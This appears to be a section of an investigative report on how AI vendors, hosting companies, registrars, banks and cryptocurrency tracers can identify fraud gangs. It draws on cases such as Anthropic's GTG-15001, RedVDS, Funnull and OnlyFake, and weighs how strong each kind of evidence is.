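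Anthropic probably chose to leave out the studio's name. It had found accounts belonging to the studio's own employees, which is strong evidence about which business was responsible. In the same report, it named Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and other Chinese companies and accused them of using Claude's answers without permission to train their own models. It did not explain why it treated the studio differently.

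### How far the published reports get

The table compares six cases using the ladder from cluster to organiser. The last column gives only what the company made public, so its investigators or the police may have gone further.

| Case | What the company said about who was responsible | Highest rung reached in public |
|---|---|---|
| Telegram romance-scam bot (Anthropic, August 2025) | Possibly a Chinese operation | Alias, but of the service and not of a person |
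| Date Bait (OpenAI, February 2026) | Very likely in Cambodia | Account |
| False Witness (OpenAI, February 2026) | Very likely in Cambodia | Account |
| Poipet network (OpenAI, July 2026) | Very likely in Cambodia, likely around Poipet | Account |
| GTG-15001 (Anthropic, September 2026) | An unnamed app studio based in China | Server |
| Seller of stolen card data (Anthropic, September 2026) | A French speaker, suspected of links to the ShinyHunters hacking group | Alias |

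None of these reports names a person. Anthropic came closest with the seller of stolen card data, for whom it published three handles. The seller had carelessly left the address of a personal server and the access codes of several Telegram bots on a victim's system.

GTG-15001 doesn't fit the ladder neatly. The servers Anthropic published are only on the third rung, but Anthropic also identified a company that directed the scheme and presumably took the profits. Identifying the company is close to the top rung, except that the public doesn't know which company it is or who runs it.

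OpenAI's public threat reports have not added another scam case since Poipet. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (OpenAI, June 2026) covered two Chinese propaganda campaigns. OpenAI thought the operators of one probably worked for a private technology company with provincial government clients, but it could not establish which institution was involved in the other. In August 2026, OpenAI exposed a Russian campaign built around a dubious think tank, according to *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

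Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) covers another report, from October. Russian operators had used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to a superior whose identity OpenAI did not know. They had also set up a research centre in Latin America whose staff apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Fraud investigators have the same difficulty identifying a manager who appears in the chats only as the recipient of a report.

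A vendor may have a suspect's name and still decide not to publish it. The name on the account could belong to someone whose identity the scammers bought, or to a worker they held by force. Publishing it would also warn the suspect, and the vendor could face a defamation claim if it were wrong. Microsoft named alleged members of a network it calls Storm-2139, but it did so in a lawsuit.

### Resellers, stolen keys and other blind spots

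When scammers use an account reseller, which buys or fakes accounts in bulk, the AI company sees what the scammers type, but the sign-up details, network address and payment card are the reseller's. GTG-15001 got its access through Chinese resellers, and most of the accounts Anthropic banned in that case belonged to the resellers' networks.

Customers of the same reseller can look like a single group because they may share accounts. Anthropic accused Alibaba of using nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers. After Anthropic banned them, Alibaba's traffic moved to a second pool of accounts, some of which also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. An analyst who took a shared account as proof of common control would have mistaken three competing companies for one group. Scam gangs that use the same reseller could be confused in the same way. Anthropic now tries to identify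 the organisation behind a set of proxy accounts before it acts, so that it can ban everything the organisation controls at once.

Resellers can also provide evidence. According to Anthropic, they often save their customers' conversations without telling them, and some sell the transcripts. A scammer who uses a reseller to hide from the vendor may therefore leave a second copy of the chats with a business that has never promised to delete them. Police would still have to find the reseller and get it to cooperate, which would be difficult if, for example, it is in China and the victim is in the United States.

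Some users don't know which company has their prompts. Anthropic reported that Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, silently forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days. A scammer's prompts to Kimi during that time could have ended up in the logs of Anthropic, a US company, under an account that Moonshot had obtained through a proxy service.

When an API key is stolen, the billing record also identifies someone other than the user. Members of the group that included the card-data seller stole AI keys from several companies they broke into, and one of them used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The key's owner may notice an unexpected bill, and Anthropic can compare the new activity with the owner's usual work. Neither clue identifies the thief, so investigators have to rely on what the thief typed.

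Scammers may also divide the work among several vendors. In GTG-15001, Claude held the conversations, while a small model from another company suggested replies for the gig workers, scored the attractiveness of faces and moderated photos. A third model edited the profile pictures, and its vendor would have seen pictures of attractive strangers, which are too common to suggest fraud on their own. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that the groups OpenAI had banned were increasingly using several models at once. Vendors can recover some of the missing context by sharing findings, as Anthropic did when it sent details of GTG-15001 to the other companies whose models the studio had used.

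If a scammer uses an open-weight model, there may be no vendor to ask. Most scammers want translation and simple messages, which don't require the strongest model available. Vendors learn about the use of open-weight models only if someone mentions it. OpenAI found one example because a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to edit status reports about covert influence work. The reports described the use of locally run Chinese models. The same user had asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and it refused. Later status reports suggested that the campaign went ahead without ChatGPT's help. The refusal meant that OpenAI saw only an account of the campaign written afterwards.

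Vendors still see some malicious use, even though private models are available. OpenAI noted in June 2026 that two Chinese propaganda groups had used ChatGPT even though the strategy for such operations emphasised local models, and it could not tell why. Scam workers may find commercial products more convenient. But no vendor can count the scams run without its models, and a disproportionate share of those probably come from the gangs most careful to avoid detection.

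## What can hosting companies and domain registrars see?

A gang that runs an open-weight model on its own machines leaves no record with an AI vendor, but it usually still needs a server for its fake website or mailing software. It rents the server from a hosting provider and buys the website's name from a domain registrar, a company that sells addresses such as example.com. Both companies keep a file on their customer, but the host's customer is often another business that rented the server and then let the scammers use it.

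### What the two companies record

A hosting provider's customer file normally contains a name, an email address, a payment method and the network addresses from which the customer logged in. The provider also records which customer used each of its own network addresses and when. Investigators who have the network address of a fake bank's website usually start with that record. They need to give the host an exact time, because a virtual machine (a simulated computer) may exist for only a day, and its address may be assigned to another customer a week later.

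A host can also copy a server's disk, which may contain victim lists, saved passwords and drafts of messages. Unlike a billing record, these can show what the customer was doing. But a host will rarely look inside a disk without a legal demand or a serious complaint, and by then the customer may have erased it.

Some hosts also keep traffic metadata, which shows which addresses exchanged data with the server and when. Encryption hides most of the content, but the metadata may include the connection the operator used to control the server, which is a useful lead unless the operator used a VPN.

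A registrar sees less of the fraud than a host does, because the website runs on someone else's server. It asks each buyer for a name, postal address, email address and phone number, and it has the account's payment and login records. It can also list every other domain in the account. That list is useful even if the name is false, because a scammer who runs forty fake websites has a practical reason to manage them from one account. Unlike banks, registrars and hosts generally don't have to check identity documents, so the name on file is only what the customer typed.

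Anyone could once read much of a registrar's file in WHOIS, a public directory. The CrowdStrike researcher who connected the handle "cpyy" to a real name relied on this kind of registration data. When the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018, ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates domain names, responded with rules that hid registrants' names and contact details from the public. Many registrars applied the rules to customers everywhere, which was simpler than working out whom the European law protected. Registrars still collect the details, but an investigator now has to request them from one registrar at a time.

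Redaction protects honest owners from spam and harassment, but it also hides links that investigators could use. Even when scammers gave false names in the directory, a name that appeared on fifty domains linked those domains to each other. The public can still see which registrar sold a domain, when the owner registered it and which servers it uses. The date alone can expose an investment firm that claims decades of experience but whose domain is three weeks old.

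A court can order a domain shut off before anyone knows who owns it. internetcases' *Microsoft secures court order disrupting malware code-signing operation* (2026) describes a case in which Microsoft sued four unidentified "John Doe" defendants. Two had allegedly sold the other two, and other criminals, fraudulently obtained certificates that made malware look trustworthy. The court ordered a registrar to bar access to a domain without waiting for the defendants' names.

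### Ordinary hosts, resellers and hosts that shield criminals

An ordinary host rents servers to almost anyone, acts on at least some complaints and obeys the courts of its country. A reseller rents servers from an ordinary host and rents them out to its own customers, usually for legitimate purposes. A "bulletproof" host promises customers that it will ignore complaints and police requests.

| Kind of host | Whose details it has | Likely response to a court order |
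|---|---|---|
| Ordinary host | Whoever rented the server, which may be a reseller | Complies, if the court has authority over it |
| Reseller | The person using the server, under whatever name they gave | Depends on the owner and the country |
| Bulletproof host | Perhaps only an alias and a cryptocurrency wallet | Ignores it |

Virtualine is a recent example of a bulletproof host. *FBI seizes 'bulletproof' hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering* (Martin, 2026) cites court records showing that it advertised on cybercrime forums for "all illegal/black hat activities", including phishing and spam. In 2025 it boasted that it had "ignored more abuse than your last three therapists". Virtualine claimed to ban child abuse material, but prosecutors allege that it did not enforce the ban. The Justice Department's *"Bulletproof" website domain seized in international law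 enforcement operation* (2026) announced that the authorities had taken over the domain where the company advertised. The domain doesn't contain customer records, so to find out who rented the servers, investigators would need the company's own computers or its suppliers' cooperation.

Those suppliers are often ordinary companies. Stark Industries, a host that appeared two weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, became a major source of cyberattacks on European targets. KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a news site about computer crime, found that much of the malicious traffic on Stark's network passed through American cloud providers. A request to one of those providers would have produced the details of Stark, or of whoever rented on its behalf, instead of the attacker's.

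Governments have named some of the people who run such hosts. The EU imposed sanctions on Stark and its two Moldovan founders in May 2025, although both men denied any part in cyberattacks. A year later, Dutch investigators looking into Stark arrested two men on suspicion of supplying resources to sanctioned entities (KrebsOnSecurity, 2026). Law360's *'Bulletproof Hosting' Providers Indicted For Aiding Hacks* describes charges in Ohio against three Russians whose hosting services allegedly helped hackers cause more than $62 million in losses. In each case the authorities acted against server suppliers, who may know little about what a particular customer did with the servers.

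### RedVDS: thousands of computers with one name

In April 2025 an executive at H2-Pharma, an Alabama drug company, asked a German supplier, Cheplapharm, whether it could accept a different kind of bank payment. The supplier's sales manager said no. Criminals who had been reading H2-Pharma's email then sent a second reply, with the same subject line and signature, saying that it could. They used the domain cheplapharrm.com, which has an extra "r". The executive sent 44 cents as a test, and the impostor confirmed that it had arrived. H2-Pharma lost more than $7.3 million, according to Microsoft's *RedVDS and the Invisible Infrastructure of Modern Cybercrime*.

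The registrar that sold the misspelled domain should have had a customer file, but the details in it could easily have been false. Microsoft connected the fraud with thousands of others through the computers the criminals used, which they rented from a service called RedVDS. It had rented out virtual Windows computers since 2019, for as little as $24 a month, and took payment in cryptocurrency.

RedVDS had set up one Windows computer and copied it for every customer without changing its identity. In its technical analysis, Microsoft reported that every RedVDS machine it identified had the computer name WIN-BUNS25TD77J. Windows normally generates the 11 characters after "WIN-" at random during installation, so two separate installations would almost never have the same name. The name also appears in the certificate that a computer presents when someone connects to it by remote desktop, so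 an outsider can sometimes read it without the host's help.

From the name alone, investigators could tell only that the machines were copies of the same original. Criminals could have been sharing a pirated copy of Windows, without a common supplier. Microsoft says its investigators followed the computer's ID and learned that users were getting receipts from RedVDS. The investigators then subscribed undercover to learn how the service worked, and traced cryptocurrency payments.

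RedVDS rented its servers from at least five ordinary hosting companies in the United States, Canada, Britain, France and the Netherlands, partly so that a customer could attack an American company from an American address. Microsoft (2026) announced that in one month more than 2,600 RedVDS machines had sent Microsoft customers an average of one million phishing messages a day. That is fewer than 400 a day per machine, although the machines were presumably also sending messages to people who used other email services. Each host would have seen only part of this traffic, and perhaps nothing unusual in it. Microsoft could see the pattern because it receives security data from computers and mailboxes worldwide.

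Microsoft linked RedVDS to about $40 million in reported losses in the United States since March 2025, almost a fifth of it from H2-Pharma alone. It later put confirmed losses worldwide at more than $66 million since 2019. Microsoft's announcement refers to more than 191,000 compromised organisations, but The Record's *Microsoft disrupts RedVDS cybercrime platform behind $40 million in scam losses* quotes the figure as 191,000 email accounts at over 130,000 organisations, which is more specific and more likely to be right.

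On the machines, Microsoft also found bulk-mailing programs, tools for collecting email addresses, VPN software and signs that some customers had used ChatGPT or other OpenAI tools to write phishing messages in better English. It listed visits to its own Copilot, the writing assistants Grammarly and QuillBot, a video editor and two services that find sales contacts. Millions of honest people use these products, so the list is more useful for understanding how the scammers worked than for proving a crime. Microsoft also reported hundreds of cases in which attackers used face-swapping, video manipulation or voice cloning, but it did not describe any of them individually.

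These traces complement an AI vendor's records. If a scammer opened ChatGPT on a RedVDS machine, OpenAI would have logged the machine's network address along with the prompts. The host could confirm that RedVDS was renting that address at the time, and the disk might show which fake invoices the scammer then sent. None of this would identify the scammer unless RedVDS had kept a record of who was using the machine.

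RedVDS said it kept no activity logs, and it let customers wipe a machine in minutes and start again with a new address. But Microsoft's screenshots of the customer dashboard show pages for transactions and recent tasks. The service also offered referral bonuses, so it must have recorded who referred whom. If such records were on the servers that German police seized, they might connect customers to email addresses, wallets and each other.

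heise online's *Raid in Germany* reports that the police made no arrests and presumed the suspects were in a Middle Eastern country, which they did not name. Microsoft calls the group behind the service Storm-2470. The company that supposedly ran it was fictitious, and its address in the Bahamas belonged to a university building that had been demolished in 2024.

Computer Weekly's *Microsoft DCU uses UK courts to hunt down cyber criminals* explains that Microsoft also sued in Britain, its first such lawsuit outside the United States, because a British company was hosting some of the infrastructure. Microsoft later wrote that this case had helped it obtain information about the operators and customers of RedVDS, but did not say what the information was. As of early December 2026, no operator appears to have been publicly named, charged or arrested since the lawsuit.

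Microsoft also sent notices to the hosting companies, and 95% of the RedVDS machines were offline within a week of its lawsuit. This protected potential victims, but a host that deletes a machine without copying its disk destroys the evidence on it. Microsoft does not say whether the hosts copied the disks first.

### Funnull and its administrator

Funnull Technology, a company based in the Philippines, also resold to criminals what it bought from ordinary providers. In May 2025 the US government sanctioned the company and Liu Lizhi, a Chinese national whom it described as an administrator. The Treasury Department's *Treasury Takes Action Against Major Cyber Scam Facilitator* links Funnull to most of the cryptocurrency investment scam websites reported to the FBI. Americans had reported losing more than $200 million to these sites, with an average loss of over $150,000.

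Funnull bought network addresses in bulk from large cloud companies and ran a content delivery network, a set of servers that relays traffic between a website and its visitors. To use such a network, a website's owner typically adds a CNAME, a public record that makes one domain name an alias for another. If a victim reports a fake trading site, an investigator who checks just its network address may trace it only to Amazon or Microsoft. An investigator who also checks the CNAME may find that it points to a name ending in "funnullcdn.com", which belongs to Funnull.

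The FBI traced 548 of these aliases to more than 332,000 domains, according to its *Infrastructure Used to Manage Domains Related to Cryptocurrency Investment Fraud Scams* (2025). It also saw hundreds of domains move from one network address to another on the same day.

This public trail let outsiders check on the cloud companies. In January 2025, the security company Silent Push reported that Funnull was still using many of the Amazon and Microsoft addresses that Silent Push had identified three months earlier. Both cloud companies promised to remove Funnull. A Silent Push researcher told KrebsOnSecurity that by May, Microsoft's addresses had disappeared from Funnull's network but Amazon's had not. Amazon replied that it had stopped hundreds of attempts by the group that year. Both statements could be true, since a customer whose account is closed can come back under another name.

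The domain records show the size of Funnull's business but not who managed it. As evidence of Liu's role, the Treasury Department cited spreadsheets and other documents in Liu's possession that covered employees, their performance and their progress on tasks. One of the tasks was assigning domain names to criminals, including names for investment fraud and phishing. These documents resemble the staff records that scam centres leave with AI vendors, and they place Liu in a management role, which evidence of a shared server could not do. The announcement does not explain how the government obtained them. Sanctions are an administrative decision, so no court has tested this evidence.

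Funnull was also a company with a known name, whereas RedVDS used an invented one. Once the government published Liu's name, other businesses could search their own records for it. Silent Push's *Numerous Western Companies May Still Need to Ban FUNNULL Admin Accounts* argued that many of them might still be providing accounts to the administrator.

The network adapted to the sanctions. Silent Push, which calls the wider operation Triad Nexus, describes its growing use of "clean" front companies. As a result, a cloud provider's customer file may contain a real business with no obvious connection to Funnull. SecurityWeek adds that the network used geo-fencing, which changes what a website shows depending on the visitor's location. An investigator in a blocked country might therefore see nothing wrong with a site that is defrauding people elsewhere.

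### What a shared server proves

Microsoft saw that at least four other criminal groups it tracks used RedVDS, as did customers of the phishing service RaccoonO365. The computer name was therefore very strong evidence that two frauds had the same supplier, but much weaker evidence that the same people committed both.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a gang that uses RedVDS for one fraud has an 80% chance of using it for the next, and that 5% of similar frauds by other gangs also use it. Finding RedVDS machines in two frauds then has a likelihood ratio of 16 (80 divided by 5) in favour of a single gang. If the police previously thought there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that one gang was responsible for both, the chance is now about 1.6%. This justifies a second look, but not treating the cases as one.

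Over 30 days, Microsoft counted about 7,300 network addresses linked to RedVDS and 3,700 lookalike domains on them, or roughly one domain for every two addresses. Two fake suppliers on the same address at the same time would therefore be a much better sign of a single gang than two machines with the same computer name.

The average Funnull alias served about 600 domains. If each customer had its own aliases, a shared alias could connect hundreds of websites to one customer. If customers shared aliases, a shared alias would show only that the websites used Funnull. The domains that moved on the same day are similarly ambiguous, because either a customer or Funnull's staff could have moved them.

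To learn who rented a particular server, investigators need records from the business that dealt directly with the scammers, which may be the one least willing to help. The documents that the Treasury Department described may be an exception, because they could identify some of Funnull's customers as well as its staff if they recorded which criminals received which domain names. The sanctions announcement named none of those customers.

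## What can banks, payment processors and cryptocurrency tracers see?

Scammers who avoid AI vendors and law-abiding hosts still have to collect the victim's money, which usually passes through a company that has checked a customer's identity documents. That customer may be the victim, a money mule or a professional launderer, so investigators have to work out what role the named person played.

### What each company has on file

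A bank has its customer's name, address and date of birth, and often a copy of a passport. It can list every payment in and out, with the account at the other end, and it logs the phone or computer used for online banking. For Ana, the invented customer whose account received scam money, the bank could check whether the logins came from her usual phone or from a device that also controls eleven other people's accounts. That device would be a better lead than any of the twelve names, because it probably belongs to whoever manages the mules.

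A business needs a merchant account to take card payments. The processor that opens the account records the business's name, owner and line of trade, and the bank account that receives its takings. Scammers with fake online shops open merchant accounts too. The *Annual Payment Fraud Intelligence Report* from Recorded Future, a security company, lists more than 3,600 such accounts for 2025, spread over more than 230 acquirers, the banks that handle card payments for merchants. That is about 16 accounts per acquirer, probably too few for most of them to notice a pattern. Recorded Future compared registration details across the accounts, found recurring combinations of country, acquirer and type of business, and concluded that the scammers probably have a routine for opening accounts. Such a pattern can link many shops to one activity cluster even if every listed owner is a front.

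A cryptocurrency exchange can connect a person to addresses on a blockchain, the public ledger that records a cryptocurrency's transactions. It keeps an identity file on each customer, as a bank does, and knows which addresses the customer sent coins to. Not every exchange has kept such files. BTC-e, which ran from about 2011 to 2017, let people open an account with only a username, a password and an email address, according to the US Department of Justice.

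Remote identity checks often rely on a photo of a document and sometimes a short video, and generative AI can fake both. In November 2024 FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that collects banks' reports of suspicious activity, warned that it had received more reports of suspected deepfakes since 2023, particularly in identity documents. Its warning signs included customers using a third-party webcam plug-in during a live check, and device data that didn't match the documents. Jacqueline Burns Koven, who heads cyber threat intelligence at the cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis, told a US Senate committee in January 2026 that merchants on Telegram-based marketplaces openly sell face-altering technology and AI software to scammers (*Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*). A forged passport makes the name on an account useless for identifying the fraudster, but the account's payment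 and login records are still genuine.

### From a victim's transfer to an exchange

Suppose Tom, the victim of a fake investment, sends £8,000 to Ben, who thinks he has found a job as a "payments agent". Ben keeps £400 and forwards the rest to Carla's account. Carla has sold her login to a recruiter, and someone else uses her account and identity documents to buy stablecoins (cryptocurrency tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar). The coins go to a private wallet, where they join money from dozens of other victims. A launderer takes the coins and hands over cash in another country, minus a fee.

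| Step | Who has the record | Whose verified name it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Tom pays Ben | Their banks | Tom, the victim, and Ben, a mule |
| Ben pays Carla's account | Their banks | Ben and Carla, both mules |
| Someone buys stablecoins as Carla | The exchange | Carla, who may never have seen the account |
| The coins move to a private wallet | Anyone who reads the blockchain | Nobody's |
| The launderer takes the coins and pays out cash | The blockchain has the coins but not the cash | Nobody's |
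| The launderer sells the coins | Another exchange | The launderer, or someone whose identity the launderer used |

The people who are easiest to identify know the least about the fraud. Ben may sincerely believe his job is legitimate and still come under suspicion. Finding the recruiter depends on evidence beyond the payments themselves, such as the device that logged in to Carla's account or the messages on Ben's phone. The gang's organiser doesn't appear in the table, and would do so only if the cash later went into a bank account or a house in the organiser's own name.

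If Tom had bought the coins himself, the only verified name on record before they reached the private wallet would have been his own. This happened to victims of Tickmilleas, a fake investment site run from a scam compound on the Myanmar-Thailand border. According to a Chainalysis article republished by Asia Times, they paid through US exchanges, and the coins then moved quickly through several wallets to addresses that pooled them. The exchanges could identify the victims, but probably none of the scammers.

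An account in the launderer's chain may also belong to a stranger whose personal details the gang stole. The US Department of Justice's *Vietnamese National Pleads Guilty To Conspiring To Commit Identity Theft* describes a man who held personal information stolen from thousands of US residents. He admitted his part in an identity-theft conspiracy linked to the laundering of at least $67 million.

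Payment records lead to the right person much more directly when one person runs the whole scam. In November 2026 a Florida court sentenced David Anthony Sanchez to 47 months in prison after he pleaded guilty to money laundering and aggravated identity theft. According to the US Department of Justice's *Port St. Lucie Man Sentenced to 47 Months in Prison* (2026), Sanchez pretended to be the popular online streamer N3ON, offered to promote a cryptocurrency project and sent its organisers an AI-generated recording of N3ON's voice. They sent about $260,000 in cryptocurrency to accounts he controlled, and he converted much of it to dollars and spent it on himself. The announcement does not say how investigators found him, but proof that he controlled the accounts and spent the money would connect him to the fraud much more firmly than the recording, which was in someone else's voice.

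### How tracers follow cryptocurrency

A blockchain lists the amount, time and addresses of every transfer. An address works like an account number with no name attached, and a gang can create thousands of them at no cost. Tracing companies first try to work out which addresses belong together, and then who controls them.

Bitcoin tracers group addresses mainly by finding ones whose coins are spent together. A wallet often has to combine coins from several addresses to cover a payment, and it needs a secret key for each address. If one transaction spends coins from addresses A and B, the same person or business probably controls both. If a later transaction spends coins from B and C, tracers add C to the group.

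Stablecoins mostly move on other blockchains, such as Ethereum and Tron, where a payment normally leaves from a single address, so the bitcoin rule doesn't work. Tracers instead look for patterns, such as twenty addresses that all forward their balance to the same wallet. This is weaker evidence, because an exchange's customers would produce the same pattern. That is a serious limitation in fraud cases, because the Chinese-language criminal groups on Telegram buy and sell in stablecoins, according to Asia Times.

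Tracers need information from outside the blockchain to identify who controls a group of addresses. They can pay a scam site a small sum and watch where it goes, or collect addresses from victims and from sellers' advertisements. Chainalysis also works with charities such as the International Justice Mission to identify the wallets of scam compounds. In one case, it followed a ransom that a trafficking victim paid from inside KK Park, a compound in Myanmar, to a wallet that also held hundreds of millions of dollars in scam proceeds.

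The ransom helps link a wallet to a place because the captive knew where the recipients were, whereas someone who lost money to a romance scam usually doesn't. The wallet probably belongs to someone closer to the organisers, since ordinary workers in a compound are unlikely to collect ransoms. To name its owner, investigators usually need the coins to reach an exchange that checked its customer's identity and will respond to legal process.

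Burns Koven testified that tracers can often start from a single payment to a scam and find hundreds of other victims' payments. This is probably cryptocurrency's most distinctive advantage for investigators, because a bank can see only the payments its own customers send or receive.

Labels on cryptocurrency addresses are always incomplete. Chainalysis' *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) raised its estimate of illicit transactions in 2023 from $24.2 billion to $46.1 billion within a year, as the company identified more addresses. An address may lack a label only because nobody has investigated it. The company's totals also combine what it calls "evidentiary attributions" with data from Signals, its system for flagging suspect addresses. This is reasonable for estimating total crime, but anyone accusing a particular person needs to know which kind of label they are relying on.

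Payment times can also suggest where a type of fraud is based. Chainalysis found that since about 2022, daily payments to "pig butchering" scams, in which scammers build a relationship before proposing a fake investment, have dropped during the seven-day Chinese New Year holiday, even after adjusting for seasons and long-term growth. This suggests that many people who run these scams or move the money take the holiday off. But the drop is in payments to these scams as a whole, and a single gang could have a quiet week for other reasons.

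### Where the trail breaks

A mixer pools coins from many users and pays each of them with coins that came from other people. Tracers may still be able to match a deposit with a later withdrawal by its amount and time, but the match is probabilistic, and less certain if many users sent similar amounts. Investigators can also pursue the mixer. In a criminal complaint, the FBI (2024) accused a man of using the mixing service Sinbad.io to transmit millions of dollars, some of which he allegedly knew came from crime.

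Use of a laundering service doesn't prove that a particular customer committed fraud. The US Department of Justice alleged that about $1.15 billion passed through addresses tied to a Russian named Ivanov, and that 32% of the bitcoin it traced to them came from addresses associated with crime. The other 68% could have come from honest customers or from criminals whose addresses had no label yet. The 32% figure is good evidence about the kind of business Ivanov ran, but it would be weak evidence against any one customer.

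Informal exchange is harder to trace than mixing. For example, a launderer accepts stablecoins from a gang in Cambodia, and an associate delivers the same value in cash or by local bank transfer in another country. The coins then belong to the launderer. A tracer who keeps following them will identify the launderer or the launderer's next customer, while the organiser's money has left the blockchain.

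Chainalysis estimates that criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, and that Chinese-language networks handled $16.1 billion of it using nearly 1,800 active wallets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026). Many of these networks advertise on "guarantee" marketplaces, which hold a buyer's payment until the seller delivers. Telegram removed some accounts of the best-known marketplace, Huione Guarantee, but Burns Koven reported that its sellers carried on elsewhere with little interruption.

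Governments sometimes name the launderers. In October 2026 the US Treasury sanctioned two Russians whom it accused of converting about $3.5 million each for North Korean companies (Greig, 2026, *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings*). The money came from North Koreans who had obtained remote jobs at US companies. The Treasury also named Kim Ki Hyok, whom it described as the leader of a group of these workers in Russia, responsible for making sure they met earnings targets. If that is right, the Treasury identified a manager as well as the people who moved the money.

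Tracers can also group addresses wrongly. Some bitcoin users combine their payments with strangers' payments to protect their privacy, and the grouping rule then treats all of them as one person. Suppose a gang has 40 addresses and a small currency dealer has 300. If one misleading transaction joins the two groups, a tracer labels all 340 addresses as the gang's. The dealer then looks like the scam's organiser, and everyone who sold coins to the dealer seems to have received money from the scam. The labels on the dealer's 300 addresses are no stronger as evidence than the one transaction that linked them to the gang.

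### What payments reveal about the use of AI

Scammers who pay an AI vendor by card leave a record with the card's issuer, which sees the vendor's name, the amount and the time. If the card is stolen, its owner may dispute the charge, and the vendor can then look up which account used it. The issuer can't see what the buyer typed into the AI tool, and the vendor may not know the card is stolen until the dispute arrives.

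Recorded Future's analysts observed an attempted fraudulent purchase from an AI service that the company says "coincided" with an espionage campaign using the same service. Anthropic disclosed the campaign in November 2025, and Recorded Future calls it the first known espionage campaign run mainly by an autonomous AI system. It treats the two events as a demonstration that hackers can use payment fraud to fund their work and hide their identities.

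The timing alone doesn't support that conclusion. Criminals offered more than 142 million stolen card records for sale in 2025, and Telegram services that test stolen cards exposed another 27 million, so somebody probably tried to buy AI access with a stolen card in most weeks of the year. A single attempt at the right time would therefore have a likelihood ratio close to 1. The evidence would be much stronger if the same network address, email or account appeared in both the purchase and the campaign.

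Other scammers buy AI with cryptocurrency. Chinese-language sellers, often on Telegram, offer face-swapping software, deepfake tools and language models. Once a tracer has identified a seller's wallet, anyone can see which wallets have paid it. Lighthouse, which sells kits for making fake websites, received more than 7,000 deposits over three years, and Chainalysis identified a Chinese-speaking scam group among the buyers.

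As with RedVDS, buying from the same seller is weak evidence that two scams share an organiser. But when a gang runs its AI tools privately, a payment to the seller may be one of the few signs of AI use that outsiders can see.

### Does AI make scams 4.5 times more profitable?

Chainalysis used these payments to compare scams. Those with a visible blockchain link to Chinese AI sellers took in $3.2 million each on average, about 4.5 times the $719,000 average for those without one. Interpol repeats this as a finding that AI makes fraud 4.5 times more profitable, but Chainalysis measured revenue, and profit also depends on what a gang pays for staff, software and laundering.

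The comparison also doesn't separate scams that use AI from scams that don't, because a gang that paid for ChatGPT by card or used a free account would fall into the group without a link. That group probably contains many AI users, since the insiders Gressel and colleagues interviewed used ChatGPT routinely. If AI does raise revenue, this misclassification would make the measured gap too small.

Another, probably bigger, problem works in the opposite direction. Large gangs have more money to spend on tools and more reason to buy them. In a hypothetical population of 100 gangs, 10 large ones take in $5 million each and 90 small ones take in $500,000 each. Eight of the large gangs and nine of the small ones buy AI tools that have no effect. The 17 buyers still average about $2.6 million, which is 4.3 times the average of about $610,000 for the other 83.

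Other figures in Burns Koven's testimony suggest that something like this is happening. Chainalysis calculated that scams using phishing kits were 688 times "more effective in dollar terms" than regular scams, and that scams buying social media accounts in bulk were 238 times more effective. It is much more likely that well-organised operations buy such things and small ones don't than that the purchases themselves raise income that much, because then every gang would have made them.

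| Chainalysis measure | Link to an AI seller | No visible link | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average revenue per scam | $3.2 million | $719,000 | 4.5 |
| Median revenue per day | $4,838 | $518 | 9.3 |
| Average transfers received per day | 35.1 | 3.89 | 9.0 |

Dividing daily revenue by daily transfers gives about $138 per transfer for the scams with a link and $133 for the others. The calculation is rough because it divides a median by an average, but it suggests that the linked scams received more payments rather than larger ones. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* interprets the gap as "the same operation reaching more people and converting more of them". The gap could equally come from bigger operations with more staff. A better test would follow individual gangs before and after their first payment to an AI seller, and compare them with gangs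 of similar size that never paid one.

### OnlyFake

OnlyFake sold digital images of forged identity documents, which customers used to pass identity checks at banks and exchanges. *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin* (Cox, 2026) reports that OnlyFake's creator, Yurii Nazarenko, began by editing passports by hand in his grandfather's apartment in Ukraine. He then built templates and a website that filled them in automatically. Once generative AI became widely available, he used it to produce faces and backgrounds, but much of the forgery was still done with ordinary software. For about $15, a customer could order an image of a driving licence that seemed to be lying on a table or sofa.

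Cox revealed OnlyFake in 2024 and used one of its documents to open an account at OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange. Between May and June, undercover FBI agents bought five documents from the site, including a US passport and a Social Security card. Frank on Fraud's *OnlyFake Boss Arrested For Creating 10,000 Fake Digital IDs* summarises the indictment, which alleges that a customer service worker gave an agent tips on getting past exchanges' identity checks. The tips were important evidence that staff knew the documents had other uses, because OnlyFake's disclaimer said they were only for use "as a joke for friends".

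Customers paid in cryptocurrency, so the FBI's purchases gave it not only the forgeries but also several payments whose amount, time and destination it knew. *Из квартиры дедушки в поле зрения ООН* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian article about Cox's interview, reports that Nazarenko cashed out through an exchange account in his own name. After Cox's first article, Nazarenko destroyed his laptop, deleted his personal email and bought a new phone, but none of this could remove the exchange's file on him or the transfers on the blockchain.

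An investigator could have followed the FBI's payments to that account and asked the exchange for the customer's name. But the US Department of Justice's *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty* does not explain how agents identified him, and the exchange records may only have confirmed a name they already had. Resistant AI's *Chasing OnlyFake* describes another lead. The company, which sells document checks, followed the site's alleged administrator across criminal forums. This person used the name Prostootrisovka to open seven forum accounts in the autumn of 2020 and later to post a list of five domains. That trail led to an alias, whereas an exchange account could supply a legal name.

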